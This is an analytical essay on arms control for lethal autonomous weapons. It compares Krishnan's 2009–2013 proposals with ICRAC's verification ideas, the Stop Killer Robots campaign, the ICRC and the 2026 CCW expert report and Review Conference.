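Altmann and Sparrow were among the four founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, an interview in the same volume as Krishnan's, Altmann demanded at least a human decision for each use of a weapon. He thought existing law would rule out autonomous attacks for one to two decades, because machines could not match human reasoning, but that military pressure would bring such attacks sooner unless an explicit rule forbade them. He preferred treaties that bind every relevant country, rather than export controls like the one Krishnan proposed, which leave the members' own weapons unrestricted.

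The rule governs what armed forces do, whereas Krishnan's verification problem concerns what a weapon could do. Much of the law of war also governs conduct. For example, it prohibits killing prisoners but doesn't require inspecting rifles to see whether they could be used that way. But part of Altmann's justification covers only a period that ends between 2020 and 2030. He granted that if robots consistently performed better than people, one could argue that humanitarian law required armies to use them. A permanent rule therefore needs a different basis, such as the principle that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

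Krishnan signed the statement from ICRAC's expert workshop, held in Berlin in September 2010. The statement declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force, and called for a ban on autonomous weapons and limits on teleoperated ones. His signature is hard to reconcile with his interview of the same year, unless he thought the principle worth declaring even though he doubted that states would comply with a ban.

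Sparrow's own proposals partly avoid the software problem. He wanted to restrict the range of unmanned weapons and the length of their missions, so that they could not wait near another country for days. If states refused, he would prohibit them from stationing armed machines within a certain distance of foreign territory in peacetime, or at least limit the destructive power of long-range ones. The distance rule is the easiest to check because a country can watch its own approaches with radar, without inspectors. Small or stealthy aircraft and submarines might still escape notice. A range limit is harder to check because refuelling in flight can extend a weapon's range. These measures would reduce the risk of surprise attack and accidental war, which Krishnan's cap addresses only indirectly. Sparrow also urged states to find a way to resist autonomy itself. He admitted that verification would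 be extremely difficult, but saw that as a reason to begin sooner.

Krishnan had asked in the interview how anyone could establish after an attack that a human had been in the loop. Gubrud and Altmann gave the most direct answer in a 2013 paper. They proposed that the state operating the weapon keep a secret record of every attack, including the images and data shown to the operator, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.

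A sealed device on the control console, called a "glass box" because its design would be public, would then compute a hash of the record. A hash is a short code derived from a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The box would store the hash with the exact time of the command to attack. Inspectors from an international organisation would periodically collect these codes, which reveal nothing about the operation. A second box on the weapon would register when it fired and receive the code from the console.

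Suppose a drone fires a missile at 14:03:10 and kills several civilians, and other states suspect that it acted alone. The organisation asks the state for the record, which it can check without seeing the source code. If the record's hash matches the stored hash and the record shows a command at 14:03:07, the state has strong evidence that somebody ordered the attack. A command timed at 14:03:15 cannot have caused the shot. If the state rewrites the record afterwards, its hash will no longer match.

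By 2014, participants in the UN talks in Geneva had begun to question whether anyone could verify a ban. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) argued that inspectors could verify that people control weapons, even though it might be impractical to verify that the weapons are not autonomous. This approach answers Krishnan's question for a state that wants to prove it is complying. It also improves on his cap by addressing the decision to kill.

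Proving that a person gave a command is easier than proving that the person exercised judgement. An operator who approved 40 attacks in a minute would still leave 40 valid records. Gubrud and Altmann tried to prevent this by requiring the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Investigators could use the recorded images to see what the operator saw and for how long. Such a strict standard would rule out much of the automation that armed forces already want, which makes agreement less likely.

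Gubrud and Altmann would make an exception for automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells when people are in danger and have no time to react, but never for automatic attacks on people. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the committee did not endorse, accepts that any line near such cases will be somewhat arbitrary, but argues that drawing one matters more than exactly where it falls. This is a reasonable reply to Krishnan's worry about definitions, since laws often draw workable lines through grey areas, but states could still design weapons to fit the exceptions.

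The larger weakness is that Gubrud and Altmann openly assume treaty members will register their remotely operated weapons, install the boxes and admit inspectors. Krishnan's case against a ban began with his expectation that powerful states would not agree to give up autonomy, and a recording device cannot change that. It also cannot reveal unregistered weapons or software that a state keeps for a major war. Gubrud and Altmann replied that effective autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal. But their treaty might still permit a weapon that finds, tracks and ranks targets and then waits for a person to approve the attack, so an army could openly test everything except attacking without approval. Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures were sufficient for weapons aimed at people and ordinary military targets, but accepted that weapons able to affect the strategic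 balance might need stronger ones.

Nobody has yet shown that such a system works between rivals. Alwardt wrote in 2021 that rules on the use of unmanned weapons still had no proven means of verification. Small drones are again the hardest case. A box cheap enough for a $20 million aircraft could cost more than a $2,000 drone, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys the box it carries. The box on the console would survive, but a drone that loses its radio link cannot receive a command or a code from it. Under Altmann's rule, the drone would then have to hold fire. Enemy jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can still attack without the link.

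## How do his proposals compare with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the UN talks?

Krishnan raised military robots as a problem for the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) three years before its members took up the subject. The CCW is a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to his East Carolina University curriculum vitae, he gave an invited paper at the Swedish National Defence Academy in September 2010 on robotics and nanotechnology as future challenges for the convention. The following week, he spoke at the ICRAC workshop in Berlin on "qualitative limits" for armed unmanned vehicles. In arms control, these are limits on what weapons can do rather than on how many a state may own. He also signed the workshop's statement.

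Krishnan's essay for E-International Relations came out in May 2013, a month after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly. He wrote that academics and peace activists had some legitimate concerns, but that these were "strongly influenced by works of science fiction" such as the Terminator and Matrix films, in which machines are simply evil. He did not name the Campaign, and its early arguments do not fit this description well. Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, had based its case on the law of war and the risk of repression, while Krishnan's own book had warned of rebellious swarms. By 2013 he and the activists both feared governments with obedient machines, and disagreed mainly about the remedy.

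In June 2013 Krishnan joined a panel on new combat systems and the ethics of war at the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens. His CV, which runs to about 2018, lists no work on the Campaign and no later work on the CCW. He moved on to neurowarfare, covert action and information warfare, so a comparison with later proposals has to start from what he wrote between 2009 and 2013.

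### From a ban to prohibitions and obligations

Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and other non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign in October 2012. They wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. One precedent was the protocol on blinding lasers, which CCW members adopted in 1995 before any army had used such lasers in war.

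The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, still collects signatures for "a treaty banning killer robots", but its detailed policy is to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The treaty would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that use sensors to target people. Anyone using other autonomous weapons would have to understand how they work and limit where, for how long and against what they operate. For example, a warship's missile defence could stay in service if the crew knew what it would fire at and switched it on only when they expected an attack. Stop Killer Robots (2025) supports this combination, which diplomats call the two-tier approach.

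This brought the Campaign closer to Krishnan's 2009 proposal to ban only particular offensive types, but their criteria still differ. Krishnan would accept a sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone who enters the strip between the two Koreas because it guards a closed area, while the Campaign would prohibit it because it targets people. A drone that searches a battlefield for tanks breaks Krishnan's rule on defensive roles, but the Campaign could accept it if its users kept enough control.

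The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions and a different body from ICRAC, has recommended a similar treaty since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. In an August working paper, ICRC (2026) proposed that the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmer's truck is not military by nature and becomes a lawful target only when fighters use it. The rule would therefore address Krishnan's concern about insurgents' trucks by barring autonomous weapons from attacking them. It would also make these weapons nearly useless against guerrillas, a drawback that Krishnan had accepted. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on its law blog, again argued for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

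### Talks by consensus

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

In 2019 CCW members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. They agreed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. They also agreed that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them. The principles cover accountability and proliferation, which Krishnan had raised in 2010, but they created no export controls and no way to divide blame between a commander and a manufacturer.

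The group's tasks became more specific only slowly. In 2021 members told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which Stop Killer Robots said fell shockingly short of what was needed. In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how support for a treaty grew after that. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had taken that view by August 2026, 66 of them CCW members.

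### The September 2026 report

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Their draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The final definition is similar but excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides both the specific target and the time.

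A cruise missile programmed to hit a bunker at noon therefore falls outside the definition, and outside what Krishnan thinks needs regulating. His tiny assassination drone is a harder case, although he gave it the same grade as the cruise missile. If it waits for days until it recognises one man, the government has chosen the target but the drone determines when to strike, so the definition arguably covers it.

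*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, summarises the measures that states agreed on. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much. The last measure addresses Krishnan's worry about human control that exists only in name.

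On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed to have several safeguards deleted from the text and succeeded, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed by Xinhua's 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted safeguards resembled rules in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump had ordered officials to revise in June.

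The chairman of the group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, nevertheless called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Presenting them at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said they still required that people be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects. This requirement keeps part of the idea of predictability. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC objected that the experts had agreed on no specific prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. The ICRC's description is fair, and the lack of specific prohibitions makes the report weaker than Krishnan's 2010 position on unpredictable machines.

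### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. On 29 October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. Midway through the conference, the Campaign counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

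Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the experts to draft a new protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could apply such a document at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

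Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text became weaker. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, the pro-treaty states accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions. They first kept a presumption that it would be a protocol, then dropped it. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the experts' task was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

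The final document requires the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". As 日本時事新聞 explains, they must set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and consider whether states need to develop that law further. They must also recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the members in 2028.

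The change of verb may matter less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted it in 2024. The experts' task has also advanced from "possible measures" in 2021 to an actual instrument. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ministry had some reason to say so. But the experts must agree their recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as they blocked negotiations in 2026. In its statement on the outcome, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

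### Three sets of rules

The table compares Krishnan's proposals, dated to the texts in which he made them, with the Campaign's present policy and the experts' report.

| | Krishnan | The Campaign | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Particular offensive types (2009); automatic retaliation and superintelligent computers in control of weapons (2010) | Weapons that people cannot meaningfully control; weapons that target people | Nothing beyond what existing law forbids |
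| Human control | No approval of each attack by defensive weapons (2010); soldiers direct robots in attacks (2013) | Meaningful human control over every use of force | Human judgement and control, to ensure compliance with the law of war |
| Roles | "Purely", later "primarily", defensive (2010) | No rule on roles; the target and the degree of control decide | No rule on roles; limits on targets, duration and area |
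| Numbers | A cap on military robots above a certain size (2010) | No cap | No cap |
| Proliferation | An export control regime and limits on civilian robots (2010) | A ban on developing and producing the prohibited weapons | No export control regime |
| Verification | Inspectors count robots, because states will not open their software (2010) | Reporting and compliance measures, with no detailed method of inspection | No international inspections |
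| Police use | Limits on use outside war zones (2013) | The same principle of human control as in war | Outside its scope |

Krishnan's proposals are the most specific on numbers and exports, the traditional subjects of arms control. The Campaign's rule on the decision to kill is stricter than his and would apply even to a single armed robot, which a cap on numbers would not restrict.

### Did the major powers behave as he expected?

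The United States and Russia have opposed every binding rule proposed in Geneva, which supports Krishnan's forecast that the countries best able to build autonomous weapons would refuse a ban. By 2026 even the Campaign was asking for less than a complete ban, and the two governments resisted much milder steps, including a promise to negotiate. They would not accept even the word "predictable" in a non-binding report. They are therefore unlikely to accept Krishnan's alternative, a treaty confining their autonomous weapons to guard duty, which would restrict them far more.

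The UN talks are a poorer test of his cap on numbers, because CCW protocols usually regulate how armies use a weapon. Limits on the size of arsenals have come from bargains between rivals who each wanted the other to have fewer weapons. Russia and the United States might still see an advantage in such a bargain, but Krishnan's precedent, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed. Russia left it in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended their participation.

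One of Krishnan's narrower proposals, against automatic retaliation, has had more success. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This comes close to Krishnan's proposal, and two major powers accepted it while the CCW talks were making little progress. However, the agreement was a political statement with no inspections, it did not include Russia, and it did not require either country to give up a weapon it was already using.

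Supporters of a wider treaty could also negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after failing to agree on them inside it. Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating AI weapons must now do the same. Without a US or Russian veto, the 98 states in the Campaign's count could write stricter rules. Krishnan's objection would then apply fully, because the leading producers would probably stay out.

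### Governments that use the weapons at home

The CCW covers few of the uses that Krishnan feared most in 2013. Members extended it in 2001 to civil wars as well as wars between states, but it does not apply to riots, isolated violence or other internal disturbances. The experts' report has the same limit, because in the chairman's summary the purpose of human judgement and control is to ensure compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict".

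No CCW protocol would cover a government's use of armed drones against demonstrators in its capital, although human rights law would still restrict the killing. If the demonstrations grew into a civil war and the government used the same drones against a rebel town, a protocol could apply, provided the government had joined it. The protocol would never cover the police drones Krishnan describes, which patrol a peaceful city with a watch list. Genocide is a crime in peace as well as in war, but that prohibition does not prevent a government from acquiring the drones beforehand.

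A protocol that restricted possession or sales could help indirectly, because armies would have fewer such weapons to lend to the police. The protocol on blinding lasers prohibits transfers as well as use, and the experts' December 2025 draft had a clause on transfer and stockpiling. A separate treaty could go further, as the mine ban does. Its members have promised never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", which includes policing and peacetime border control. The Campaign wants rules for all use of force, so on domestic use it is closer to Krishnan than the Geneva talks are.

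The governments most likely to use armed robots against their own people have the least reason to join either kind of treaty. But some would have to buy the robots abroad, and a ban on transfers would bind any supplier whose government had joined.
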